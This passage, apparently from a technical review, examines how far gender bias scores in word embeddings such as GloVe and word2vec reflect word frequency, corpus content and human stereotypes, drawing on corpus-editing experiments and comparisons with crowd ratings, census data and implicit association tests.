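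With GloVe, the order of the words changed as well as the signs of their scores. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" all scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", shifted in the same way as words that people only associate with one gender.

Two further checks suggest that the effect isn't peculiar to the word "he". Making "she" rarer instead gave the corresponding results for SGNS and GloVe but not for FastText, an exception Valentini and colleagues could not explain. Changing the frequency of "european" relative to "african", or of "poor" relative to "rich", had similar effects on scores for ethnicity and wealth.

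The experiment changes more than word frequency. A sentence with "he" often also contains "his" or "him", and it may come from a man's biography. Deleting millions of such sentences removes male contexts from words like "wrestler", so second-order associations in the text change too. Most of the shift probably still comes from frequency, because losing male contexts would hardly make "lioness" more male, and the frequency effect also appeared in the shuffled text, which had no associations.

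The most extreme versions are also unrealistic. When "he" occurs 10,000 times, "she" is over 300 times as common. The first step is closer to what a researcher might encounter, because it changes the ratio from 3.4 uses of "he" for each "she" to 3.4 uses of "she" for each "he".

### Which comparisons this puts in doubt

Word frequency most easily distorts the sign of a single common word's score. If "he" is more common than "she", a neutral word will not score zero, so a slightly male score for a common word is weak evidence of a stereotype. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem on pairs of unequal frequency gives a different reason for the same caution. Only 5% of the words in the Wikipedia vocabulary occur more than 10,000 times, but they probably include many of the everyday words that researchers want to score.

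In SGNS, the artifact pushes common words towards male, so it can't explain why "nurse" scores as female. It is more of a problem for male scores of common words. In GloVe, it also makes female scores of rare words less reliable.

Comparing two words is safer if they are about equally common, because the artifact then shifts both scores by a similar amount and largely cancels out. The same is true of WEAT if its two groups of target words have similar frequencies. This cancellation can't be relied on when comparing a common word with a rare one, and ranking a whole vocabulary from most male to most female involves many such comparisons.

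Comparisons between corpora carry a different risk, because the relative frequency of the gendered words may change from one corpus to the next. Sakai and colleagues compared Japanese texts year by year and resampled their word lists to allow for the choice of words. Resampling doesn't correct for changes in how often the texts mention women and men, but their results provide a partial check. The scores of work and politics words changed over time, while those of home words showed no significant trend. A change in the counts of gendered words should have moved all three groups, unless the groups themselves differed in frequency. Outside gender research, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found that the frequency of names explained a correlation between WEAT scores and regional attitudes (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*).

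### Removing articles that raise the score

In the cases described so far, the scores changed even though the associations in the text did not. Other experiments change the associations to test whether the scores change too.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked how much each article in a corpus contributes to a WEAT effect size. Deleting each article in turn and retraining the embedding was not feasible, because one of their two corpora contained 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The effect of a single article would also be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

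They therefore predicted the effect from the mathematics of GloVe. For every word i and neighbour j, GloVe compares the co-occurrence count Xᵢⱼ with the vectors wᵢ and cⱼ and two learned constants, and it minimises the total of

f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

where f gives more weight to larger counts. Deleting an article lowers some of the counts, so the old vectors no longer give the smallest error. Brunet and colleagues held the neighbour vectors and the constants fixed and estimated where each word's vector would move:

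new wᵢ ≈ old wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the change in the slope of the error at the old vector caused by the deletion. The matrix Hᵢ describes how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. For the newspaper corpus, the full calculation would need a matrix with about 86 million rows, but the simplification reduces this to a 200-by-200 matrix for each word. It also means that the program has to update only the WEAT words that occur in the article.

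Brunet and colleagues ran this on two WEAT tests. One compared science and arts words on their association with male and female words, and the other compared musical instruments and weapons on their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. They then tested the predictions by deleting whole sets of articles and training five new embeddings on what was left. Across the sets they had selected for their large effects, the predicted and measured effect sizes had an r² of at least 0.985 for both tests in both corpora. (The second corpus was the Simple English Wikipedia.)

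As a control, random sets of articles were also deleted. Only two of the 36 random sets changed an effect size significantly, about what chance would produce, compared with 38 of the 40 selected sets. In the newspaper corpus, the science and arts test originally had an effect size of 1.14, with science words on the male side. Deleting 1,000 selected articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed that result, while none of the random sets of 10,000 articles had a significant effect.

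Brunet and colleagues chose these articles for their effect on the score, so the reversal is less alarming than it sounds. Removing the most extreme cases can change many averages. The result still shows that the score depends on identifiable passages of text, and the random deletions show that not every small change to the corpus affects it.

After Brunet and colleagues deleted the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, the effect size in word2vec embeddings (trained with CBOW, a relative of SGNS) also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. When they projected the science and arts words onto a gender direction in GloVe, those scores also moved as expected. The projection result is the most relevant to gender scores because it connects them to the content of particular articles.

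Many of those articles are obviously related to the stereotype. The ones that strengthened the association between science and men included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of scientists elected to the National Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. The ones that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists.

But some of the examples show that the score can differ greatly from what a reader would understand. One of the articles that lowered it most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", on unequal pay and recognition. A reader would learn from it that astronomy favours men, but it affects the embedding by using "women" and "astronomy" together. Four of the 25 articles that lowered the score most were about hormone therapy or oestrogen research. They use female words near scientific ones because they discuss female patients, and they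 contain no obvious message about who should be a scientist. The experiment therefore gives more support to reading the score as a measure of which words occur together than as a measure of what the text conveys.

Second-order association also affected the results. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only words with similar meanings. Brunet and colleagues also chose articles using a measure based on positive PMI, which depends on direct co-occurrence. Deleting the ten Simple English Wikipedia articles chosen this way lowered the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten chosen by their own method.

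Word frequency also mattered here. Many of the most influential newspaper articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their WEAT word lists. A few articles can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and WEAT gives "hers" the same weight as "she". This effect differs from the frequency direction, but it similarly makes the score for "science" depend partly on how often writers happened to use one or two uncommon words.

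Later researchers have used such edits to produce embeddings with a known level of bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) draws on an earlier method that lowers the bias by removing stereotyped sentences, such as "He is a physician", and raises it by removing sentences that contradict the stereotype.

### Swapping men and women in the text

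If a gender score comes from the text, replacing "he" with "she" and "she" with "he" in half of the documents should bring it close to zero. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of this idea on Gigaword news text and on Wikipedia. In the first, they swapped the words in a list of gendered pairs throughout a copy of the corpus, then added that copy to the original. In the second, they swapped such words in a random half of the documents and also swapped first names, using 2,500 names for each gender. They paired each name with one of the other gender that was about as common and as typical of its gender.

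The table gives WEAT effect sizes for two tests that use pronouns and other gendered words. Positive values mean that mathematics or science is on the male side and the arts are on the female side.

| Training text | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| News, original | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| News, swapped copy added | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| News, words and names swapped in half the documents | −0.19 | 0.48 |
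| Wikipedia, original | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Wikipedia, swapped copy added | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Wikipedia, words and names swapped in half the documents | 1.05 | 1.37 |

In the news text, the effects fell sharply and were no longer significant once names were swapped as well, which is good evidence that the effects came from the text. A third test, which acted as a control, compared male and female names on their association with career and family. Swapping only pronouns and common nouns barely changed its effect, from 1.74 to 1.79, as expected for a test based on names. But swapping the names as well reduced it only to 1.45.

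The effect sizes for Wikipedia hardly changed, which is puzzling because adding a swapped copy of the corpus should make "he" and "she" occur in almost the same contexts. Names and gendered words missing from the swap list may preserve some of the original pattern. The swap may also have removed more of the association than the table shows, because the effect size would stay the same even if every word's score shrank to a tenth of its original value.

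Swapping also makes male and female words about equally common, which could explain some of the fall in the score for the news text. To separate this effect from that of the changed content, a researcher could first balance the word counts without swapping and then measure how much further swapping lowers the score.

### Inserting sentences and asking readers

None of these experiments tested what people understand from the text. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller et al., 2025) did, using German news. The study was about Italians rather than gender, and its scale ran from fear to admiration, but it bears on gender scores because the measure is almost the same. The score of the German word for "Italian" was its mean cosine with admiration words minus its mean cosine with fear words, divided by the standard deviation of those cosines.

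Readers can't go through the whole corpus, which had about 700,000 articles in the original study, so Müller and colleagues prepared small packages of sentences. Each package contained 347 pairs of sentences that worked by indirect association. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor who keeps his private life private, and another might call some actor's performance admirable. Neither sentence describes Italians as admirable, but the word "actor" links Italians to admiration. In the fear package, the linking words included "escalation". A control package had no such links to either emotion.

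They then removed every mention of Italians from the news corpus and inserted one package at a time. All three packages had the same number of pairs, so the word for "Italian" should have been about equally common in each version of the corpus. Differences in the word's frequency are therefore unlikely to explain differences between the scores.

A single embedding would have been unstable because the word appeared only about 300 times, so Müller and colleagues trained GloVe 100 times on each version. The median score was on the admiration side for the admiration package and on the fear side for the fear package. The control package's median was between them but closer to the admiration package's, and the scores of those two packages overlapped. A researcher who trained only one embedding on each version could have ranked those two in the wrong order.

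In the second half of the study, 1,937 members of a German online panel each read 50 sentences from one of the packages. They used seven-point scales to rate how positively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and how much fear the sentences expressed towards them. The participants were 53 years old on average, and about five in six had the highest German school-leaving qualification.

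Readers' ratings mostly followed the embedding scores. Those who read the fear package found the portrayal the most negative, and those who read the admiration package found it the most positive. The package they read explained 20% of the variation in ratings of how positive the portrayal was, 21% in ratings of admiration and 16% in ratings of fear. Müller and colleagues had designed the study to detect an effect as small as 2%.

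Contrary to one prediction, readers of the admiration package saw no less fear of Italians than readers of the control package did. The formula places fear and admiration at opposite ends of one scale, so more admiration always counts as less fear. Gender scores have the same structure, since a word can become more female only by becoming less male. "Parent" could therefore score zero even if it were strongly associated with both women and men.

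The way Müller and colleagues chose the sentences affects how much the agreement proves. They used an embedding to find the linking words, so it is unsurprising that the retrained embeddings separated the packages. The readers' ratings are the independent evidence. But the readers saw both halves of the pairs in random order, including sentences that openly expressed fear or admiration, and the fear package covered more unpleasant subjects. They may have judged the overall mood of the sentences more than what the sentences implied about Italians. They also rated the portrayal rather than their own opinions, so the study tests what a text conveys and not what people believe.

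Müller and colleagues chose Italians partly because news coverage of them was balanced, which made both kinds of sentence plausible. Gender and occupation would be a harder case. The researchers suggest testing whether sentences that associate men with nursing can overcome the stereotype readers already hold. If the sentences can't, the embedding score would change with the new text but readers' impressions would not.

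### One score with two parts

A gender score can respond to these edits and still depend on bare word counts, because it adds the two influences together. Take vectors of length 1 and split each into a part along the frequency direction u and a remainder r. The DB/WA score is then exactly

score(w) = r(w) · [r(she) − r(he)] + cos(w, u) × [cos(she, u) − cos(he, u)]

The second term is the frequency artifact described earlier, and deleting sentences with "he" changes it. Inserting or removing passages about female scientists mainly changes the first term. In practice the two terms are harder to separate, because frequency affects more than one direction and any of these directions may also carry some meaning.

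Suppose the first term in an older corpus is +0.10 for "nurse" and −0.05 for "engineer". Both words are common, and "he" is more common than "she", so the second term is −0.045 for each, as in the earlier example. Their scores are +0.055 and −0.095. In a newer corpus, writers use the two words in the same contexts as before but mention women as often as men. The second term disappears, and the scores become +0.10 and −0.05. A researcher comparing the two corpora might report that nursing had become almost twice as female and engineering only about half as male, when the only change was how often writers mentioned women relative to men.

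## Comparison with human judgements and social statistics

Experiments that edit a corpus show what changes a gender score, but not whether published scores match anything outside the text. To check this, researchers have compared scores with people's ratings of words, employment and census figures, and the results of reaction-time tests. Random noise or a badly chosen formula would be unlikely to rank "nurse" and "carpenter" the way people do, so a close match is the strongest evidence that the scores measure stereotypes.

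### Occupations

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers in the United States to judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections on the (she, he) direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked about the stereotypes of the workers' culture rather than the workers' own views, because people agree more about cultural stereotypes and may be more comfortable discussing them. The ratings therefore measure what the workers thought the common stereotype was. A worker could rate "surgeon" as stereotypically male without believing that men make better surgeons.

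The correlation of 0.51 is well below the 0.81 between scores from two different embeddings. With only ten votes per word, noise in the ratings probably explains some of the gap. The rest may come from something the two embeddings share with each other but not with people.

In a later study, *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared scores with ratings from the same crowd experiment and found a much closer match. They averaged the vectors of a list of female words and those of a list of male words, then scored each word by the difference between its distances from the two averages. In the Google News embedding, these scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the crowd ratings. Averaging over many gendered words probably helped, since scores from a single pair are unstable. The two results aren't directly comparable,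 though, because Garg and colleagues also used only occupations with census data, and an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

For this comparison, the paper reports r² and doesn't print the figure 0.81. r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, and the correlation r is its square root. The table converts the main results to r.

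| What the scores were compared with | Reported r² | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations in 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Crowd ratings, for occupations that also have census data | 0.655 | 0.81 |
| Women's share, for the same occupations | 0.452 | 0.67 |
| Women's share, separately for each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.123 | at least 0.35 |
| Ratings of 230 adjectives from 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |

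Later papers have confused r and r². The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the first result as r = 0.50, which makes the match look weaker than it was. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, quote correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity from the original study. Those numbers match the study's r² values of 0.655 and 0.146, which correspond to correlations of 0.81 and 0.38.

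In the comparison with employment, the fitted line passes close to zero, so occupations with about equal numbers of women and men tend to have scores near zero. When Garg and colleagues kept only professional occupations, such as "nurse", "engineer" and "judge", the correlation was 0.77.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found an even higher correlation in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the paper that introduced WEAT. They scored 50 occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in 2015. They calculated each score by dividing the word association (WA) score, with eight words for each gender, by the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. As with the WEAT effect size, a small but consistent difference can therefore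 produce a high score.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.71 is large, because the first figure means that 81% of the variation is shared and the second only 50%. The two studies used different text, training methods, formulas and occupations, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also had to simplify the official job titles, because their embedding had no vectors for phrases. They shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer", for example, and dropped titles they couldn't shorten this way.

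Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the same test on 50 first names that both women and men use, such as "Taylor" and "Leslie". The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. Few people would call the gender balance of a name a stereotype, so the result shows that the scores can reflect a fact about whom a text mentions. The researchers chose names across the whole range from mostly male to mostly female, which tends to raise a correlation. They also removed the 20% of names that were least typical of names in the embedding, since words like "Will" have other meanings.

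### Stereotypes or the workforce

A match with employment figures doesn't by itself support the view that the scores measure stereotypes. If most nurses are women, accurate reporting about nurses will mention women often, and "nurse" will score as female even if no writer holds any view about who should be a nurse. The word counts in Wikipedia matched employment figures almost as well as embedding scores did.

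Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities. In the 2017 preprint of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, they fitted a joint regression of this form:

score = a + b × (crowd rating) + c × (women's share of the occupation)

The regression estimates how much each quantity adds once the other is taken into account. If the scores only mirrored the workforce, the crowd ratings would add nothing to the employment figures, and b would be close to zero. The result was the opposite. The crowd ratings remained strongly significant (p below 0.00001), while women's share of the occupation did not (p above 0.2). (The preprint used the logarithm of the ratio of women to men in place of the plain percentage.)

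Garg and colleagues make the same point with residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. They predicted each occupation's embedding score from its share of women, then did the same for its crowd rating. The two sets of residuals had a correlation of 0.81 in the published paper and 0.65 in the preprint. So when an occupation's embedding score is more female than predicted from its share of women, its crowd rating tends to be as well.

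The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. In the published r² values, employment leaves 54.8% of the variation in the scores unexplained. The crowd ratings alone explain 65.5%, which is 20.3 percentage points more than employment does. Adding them to employment must therefore account for at least 20.3 of the 54.8 points, or 37%, so the residual correlation must be at least 0.61, the square root of 0.37. For it to reach 0.81, the crowd ratings and the employment figures would have to correlate with each other at either about 0.38 or about 0.96. In the preprint, that correlation works out to about 0.79. The change in how the two versions measured employment seems too small to explain such a difference.

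A residual correlation of 0.61 is good evidence, though not proof, that the scores contain something people recognise as a stereotype and that employment figures don't capture. It falls short of proof because the employment figures are an imperfect record of the workers that writers and readers come across. The Google News text is older than the 2015 figures, and news stories and films may show a different mix of people from the census. Crowd workers might be reporting that mix accurately. The ratings also depend heavily on employment, so a regression on a limited number of occupations can't separate the two precisely. The p-value above 0.2 in the preprint means there was no clear evidence of an extra effect of employment, but one may still exist.

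### Reaction times and languages

People asked about stereotypes may not answer frankly or may not know their own associations. Psychologists developed the implicit association test (IAT) to avoid this problem. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, using two keys. In one round, one key stands for both "male" and "career" and the other for both "female" and "family". In another round, the pairings are reversed. If someone is slower in the reversed round, researchers infer that the person associates men with careers and women with family.

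WEAT copies the design of this test, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published version of the 2016 draft, concluded that text contains recoverable traces of historic biases. The draft gives these effect sizes for the three gender tests:

| Association tested | People (IAT) | Embedding (WEAT) |
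|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All three associations have the same direction in people and in the embedding. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that the sizes can't be compared across the columns. The IAT effect size depends on how much results vary between people, and the WEAT effect size depends on how much scores vary between words, so a WEAT value of 1.81 doesn't mean that web text is more biased than the people who took the test. Agreement on direction in three tests is also weak evidence, because a measure that scored work as male for some unrelated reason would still agree with the first test.

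Comparing many languages is a stricter test because it can show whether stronger associations in text go with stronger associations in people. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries. They adjusted the results for age, gender and the order of the rounds, then averaged them by country and compared them with embeddings of each country's main language.

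The first check of the method used 4,671 English words that people had rated from male to female. The ratings correlated at 0.63 with gender scores from embeddings trained on film and television subtitles, and at 0.59 with scores from embeddings trained on Wikipedia. This test is broader than one on occupations alone, and it suggests that embeddings order ordinary English words by gender fairly well.

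Across languages, the strength of the career and family association in text correlated with IAT results at 0.48 for Wikipedia (25 languages) and 0.50 for subtitles (20 languages). These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on so few languages. The 95% interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so the relationship could be very weak or strong.

The embeddings did not reliably predict what people said openly. After the IAT, participants rated how strongly they associated career and family with men and women. These ratings correlated with the embedding scores at 0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Text may reflect associations that people hold but don't state. Alternatively, people in different countries may use rating scales differently, which would hide a real relationship.

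In a Carnegie Mellon University news release, Lewis notes that critics have questioned the IAT's reliability and how well it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. In this data, however, countries with stronger average implicit associations tended to have a smaller share of women among graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (a correlation of −0.54).

Lewis and Lupyan say their design can't show whether language shapes people's associations, people's associations shape language, or a third factor influences both. Economic development is one possible third factor. Countries with older populations, which tend to be richer, had stronger implicit associations, even after results were adjusted for each participant's age. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* later extended the comparison to 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 corpora of web text in different languages,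 and reported stronger stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. Those languages also tend to have more text online, so their embeddings may simply capture associations of any kind better.

A second analysis by Lewis and Lupyan avoids much of this difficulty by comparing British and American English. For each of 31 IATs, they predicted in advance that speakers of the dialect with the stronger association in its text would also show the stronger association on the test, and the results supported this. The two countries are similarly rich and both have a great deal of text, so neither wealth nor the amount of text easily explains the result. But most of the 31 tests may have had little to do with gender, so the result supports embedding association scores in general more than it supports gender scores.

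### Which beliefs the scores capture

The studies above mostly used words likely to show strong gender differences. Joseph and Morgan tested a wider range of beliefs to find out when embeddings match surveys. They chose 57 words for kinds of people, which they call identities, including "judge", "nurse", "toddler", "thug" and "senator". They asked 247 crowd workers to rate four identities each, with 15 people rating each identity.

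The questions covered 17 dimensions. Respondents placed each identity on sliding scales from bad to good, powerless to powerful, inactive to active, young to old, and "always male" to "always female". They estimated what percentage of people with each identity belonged to each of five racial or ethnic categories. They also rated how strongly each identity made them think of each of seven areas of life, such as family, politics and medicine.

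Joseph and Morgan compared the average answers with scores from 12 ready-made embeddings, using several word lists and five families of formulas. They added three existing sets of ratings, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' data on 287 occupations. Averaged over these combinations, the correlation between embedding and survey was only 0.32. The choice of embedding could lower it by as much as 0.35, and no embedding was best for everything. The choice of formula made little difference.

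How well embeddings matched human judgements depended most on which belief was being measured. Embeddings captured gender far better than race, although people notice both almost automatically when they meet someone. Garg and colleagues found a similar gap, with their scores correlating at 0.71 with women's share of occupations, compared with 0.53 for Hispanic workers' share and 0.25 for Asian workers' share.

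Joseph and Morgan found that most of these differences could be explained by how widely the identities' average survey ratings varied along each dimension. Embeddings tended to match the survey better on dimensions where the averages varied more, and the correlation between this variation and accuracy was 0.91. Their list included "mother", "father", "lady" and "guy", so the gender ratings covered almost the whole scale. They point out that a list of identities that differed strongly by race but not by gender might have reversed the result, so the advantage of gender depends partly on which words researchers choose to test.

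The correlations with occupations are probably high partly because the share of women in different occupations covers almost the whole range, from carpenters, who are nearly all men, to dental hygienists, who are nearly all women. A researcher who scored only jobs with between 40% and 60% women would probably find a much weaker relationship, even with the same embedding and formula.

Joseph and Morgan also measured accuracy for individual beliefs. To test the belief about how old a "boy" is, for example, they took every identity that respondents had clearly rated as younger or older than "boy" and counted how many the embedding placed on the correct side. On average, embeddings ranked 74.9% of the comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For the gender of Bolukbasi and colleagues' occupations, the figure was 82.1%.

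These percentages are somewhat optimistic because, for each dimension, Joseph and Morgan used the combination of embedding, word list and formula that had the highest correlation with the survey. A researcher studying 1910 has no survey to compare against and would have to guess which combination works best.

Accuracy was also uneven across identities. Embeddings ranked identities at the extremes of a dimension almost perfectly, and people usually agreed closely about these. Accuracy varied a great deal for identities nearer the middle. The factors Joseph and Morgan examined explained only about a third of the overall variation in accuracy. Embeddings ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly by the share of the group that was Black, but did poorly with "liberal", which was similar in the other respects the study measured. Joseph and Morgan conclude that researchers may be safest studying only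 the most extreme results.

When they built the gender direction from "male" and "female", the words at the ends of the survey's scale, the correlation for gender fell by about 0.5 compared with a direction based on "he" and "she". This seems odd, because "male" and "female" are the most explicit gender words in English. But Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed that both words lie on the female side of their gender direction, and speculated that this might be because phrases such as "male nurse" put "male" near words associated with women.

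### Personality traits and animal names

Zhang and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They used two lists of words whose gender they treated as known. The first came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in men, such as "assertive", and in women, such as "compassionate". They dropped traits missing from the Google News embedding and added related forms such as "assertiveness", which gave them 27 male and 31 female words. The second list contained 13 pairs of animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster".

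They recorded whether each measure gave each word the expected sign, and used kappa to express how far the results beat chance.

| Measure | Traits, mean of ten pairs | Traits, (she, he) | Animals, mean of ten pairs | Animals, (she, he) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB/WA | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| RIPA | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| NBM | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

These results are easier to judge as numbers of correct words. Half of the animal names are female, so chance agreement is 50%, and accuracy is (1 + kappa)/2. A kappa of 0.54 then means an accuracy of 77%, or 20 of the 26 animals. Guessing by coin toss would get 20 or more right only about once in 200 attempts, so the measure clearly detects something. But it gets six animals wrong, even though the answer is usually part of the word's definition. The average kappa of 0.15 for NBM corresponds to 15 of 26, and guessing would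 do at least that well more than a quarter of the time.

Some of the errors may come from the test itself. "Lion" can mean a male lion or any lion, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a score near zero would be reasonable for it. Writers also often call animals "it", so there are few direct links to "he" or "she". It would be fairer to test whether "lioness" scores as more female than "lion", and "hen" as more female than "rooster". That would cancel out anything that shifts both words in a pair equally, including the frequency effects described in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues report only the signs of the scores. Ambiguity can't explain every error, though, since NBM scored "bull" as female with the pair (woman, man).

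The results for traits are worse. An average kappa of 0.17 means that DB/WA classified about 34 of the 58 words correctly, compared with 29 expected by chance. The (she, he) pair did better, with about 39 correct, and (mother, father) had about 42. The pairs (woman, man), (girl, boy) and (female, male) were close to chance.

The trait list has two weaknesses as a standard of truth. It is 50 years old, and some of its stereotypes may have faded before journalists wrote the Google News text. It also records which traits people considered desirable in each sex, and these are not necessarily the traits that writers mention more often in connection with that sex. Zhang and colleagues defend the list as one of the most widely accepted measures of gender roles, and cite research that used it to find gendered language in job advertisements.

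The 31 female words are not 31 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 14 traits. For example, "shy", "shyly" and "shyness" are counted as three words. Several words also have common meanings unrelated to personality. In news text, "tender" is often a bid for a contract, "yielding" may describe a bond, and "warm" may describe the weather. The score of "tender" may therefore reflect its use in business news more than any belief about women.

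Even so, the poor result isn't just a product of an old list. Garg and colleagues compared adjective scores from the 1970s and 1990s with ratings that people gave in 1977 and 1990, so their stereotypes were from about the right time. The lower of the two correlations was still only about 0.31. If two sets of scores are normally distributed around zero with a correlation r, the share of words with the same sign in both is

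1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.31, this gives agreement on 60% of signs, or a kappa of 0.20, which is almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found on average. The two results for personality traits are about equally weak, although one paper presents its result as support for embeddings and the other as a failure. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.81 gives agreement on 80% of signs, or a kappa of 0.60, which is why occupations look so much better.

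The choice of words can change the result even more than the choice of formula. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to suggest words that capture gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football", and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. The ten base pairs gave these words the expected sign in 75% to 91% of cases, averaging 86%, or a kappa of about 0.71. The same Google News embedding, with essentially the same ten pairs, averaged 0.17 on Zhang and colleagues' traits. Words that many people suggest independently are likely to be the clearest examples of a stereotype, and Joseph and Morgan's results would predict high accuracy for such words.

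A good result for "sewing" therefore doesn't justify trusting the score of "loyal". Garg and colleagues similarly advise against relying on the rank of any one word. In their historical embeddings, "hysterical" dropped off the list of words most associated with women during the twentieth century, while "emotional" became more strongly associated with them. In the Google News embedding, however, "hysterical" was more strongly associated with women than "emotional" was.

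### A correlation with the wrong cause

Even a statistically significant match with outside data can arise for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. The clearest example is a study of race by Van Loon and colleagues, who collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all areas, then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. For each area, they used WEAT to measure whether typically White names were closer to pleasant words than typically Black names were. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

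They compared these scores with five regional measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table gives standardised coefficients, which equal correlations when there are no controls.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Social and economic | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
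| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were significant both before and after controlling for poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region. The relationships with the IAT and explicit bias had the expected sign, but the other three had the wrong sign, since areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias in their tweets. A researcher who had looked only at the IAT and explicit bias might have concluded that the measure was valid.

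How often people in each area used the names explained these relationships. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, whatever people write about those with the names. Black names were rare in tweets from areas with few Black residents, and those areas also had higher average IAT bias. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among all the names in the test, none of the five relationships was significant.

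Van Loon and colleagues say in their abstract that name frequency explains all the correlations. Their table supports a slightly weaker claim, because the coefficient for segregation was −0.12 with each of the three sets of controls, and the coefficient for explicit bias fell by a little more than half. With 214 areas, a real but small relationship could easily fail to reach significance. Even so, the scores had no detectable value beyond a count of names.

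This problem is less serious for comparisons between occupations, because all the occupations in one embedding are scored with the same gendered words, so the relative frequency of "he" and "she" is the same for each. For frequency to produce a correlation of 0.8 with crowd ratings, the occupations' own frequencies would have to match their stereotypes closely, yet "nurse" and "teacher", which are stereotyped as female, are common words. The problem is more serious for comparisons between languages, because the relative frequency of the male and female words in the test may differ from one language to another.

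Comparisons over time face the same risk. Garg and colleagues found that the average occupation score moved from male towards neutral between the 1950s and the 1990s, closely following the rise in women's share of those jobs. They interpret this as a decline in bias. But if books mentioned women more often over that period, changes in word frequency could explain part of the shift. With only nine decades of data, almost any two quantities that rise steadily after 1950 will appear to track each other.

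Garg and colleagues also found that occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored as male in every decade. They describe this as an additional bias against women. The frequency effect would produce the same result if male words were more common than female ones in the books. Both explanations could be true, and the scores alone are not enough to separate them.

Some evidence suggests that word frequency doesn't fully explain the scores. From the 1960s to the 1990s, adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", became more associated with women, while adjectives for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant change. As with the Japanese scores for home and work, a change in word frequency alone should have changed the scores of both groups. But the change for competence words was only 0.005 per decade, so a modest difference in word frequency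 between the two groups might produce it.

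## Removing the gender direction: what remains, and what applications do

If a gender score captured all of the gender association in a word's vector, setting the score to zero would remove that association completely. Researchers can test this because simple arithmetic can set any word's score to exactly zero. Engineers use the same arithmetic to reduce bias in embeddings, which they call debiasing, so there is also evidence on how software behaves with the edited vectors.

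### Setting a score to zero

Let g be the gender direction, scaled to length 1. Debiasing by projection subtracts from a word's vector its component along g:

w₀ = w − (w · g) g

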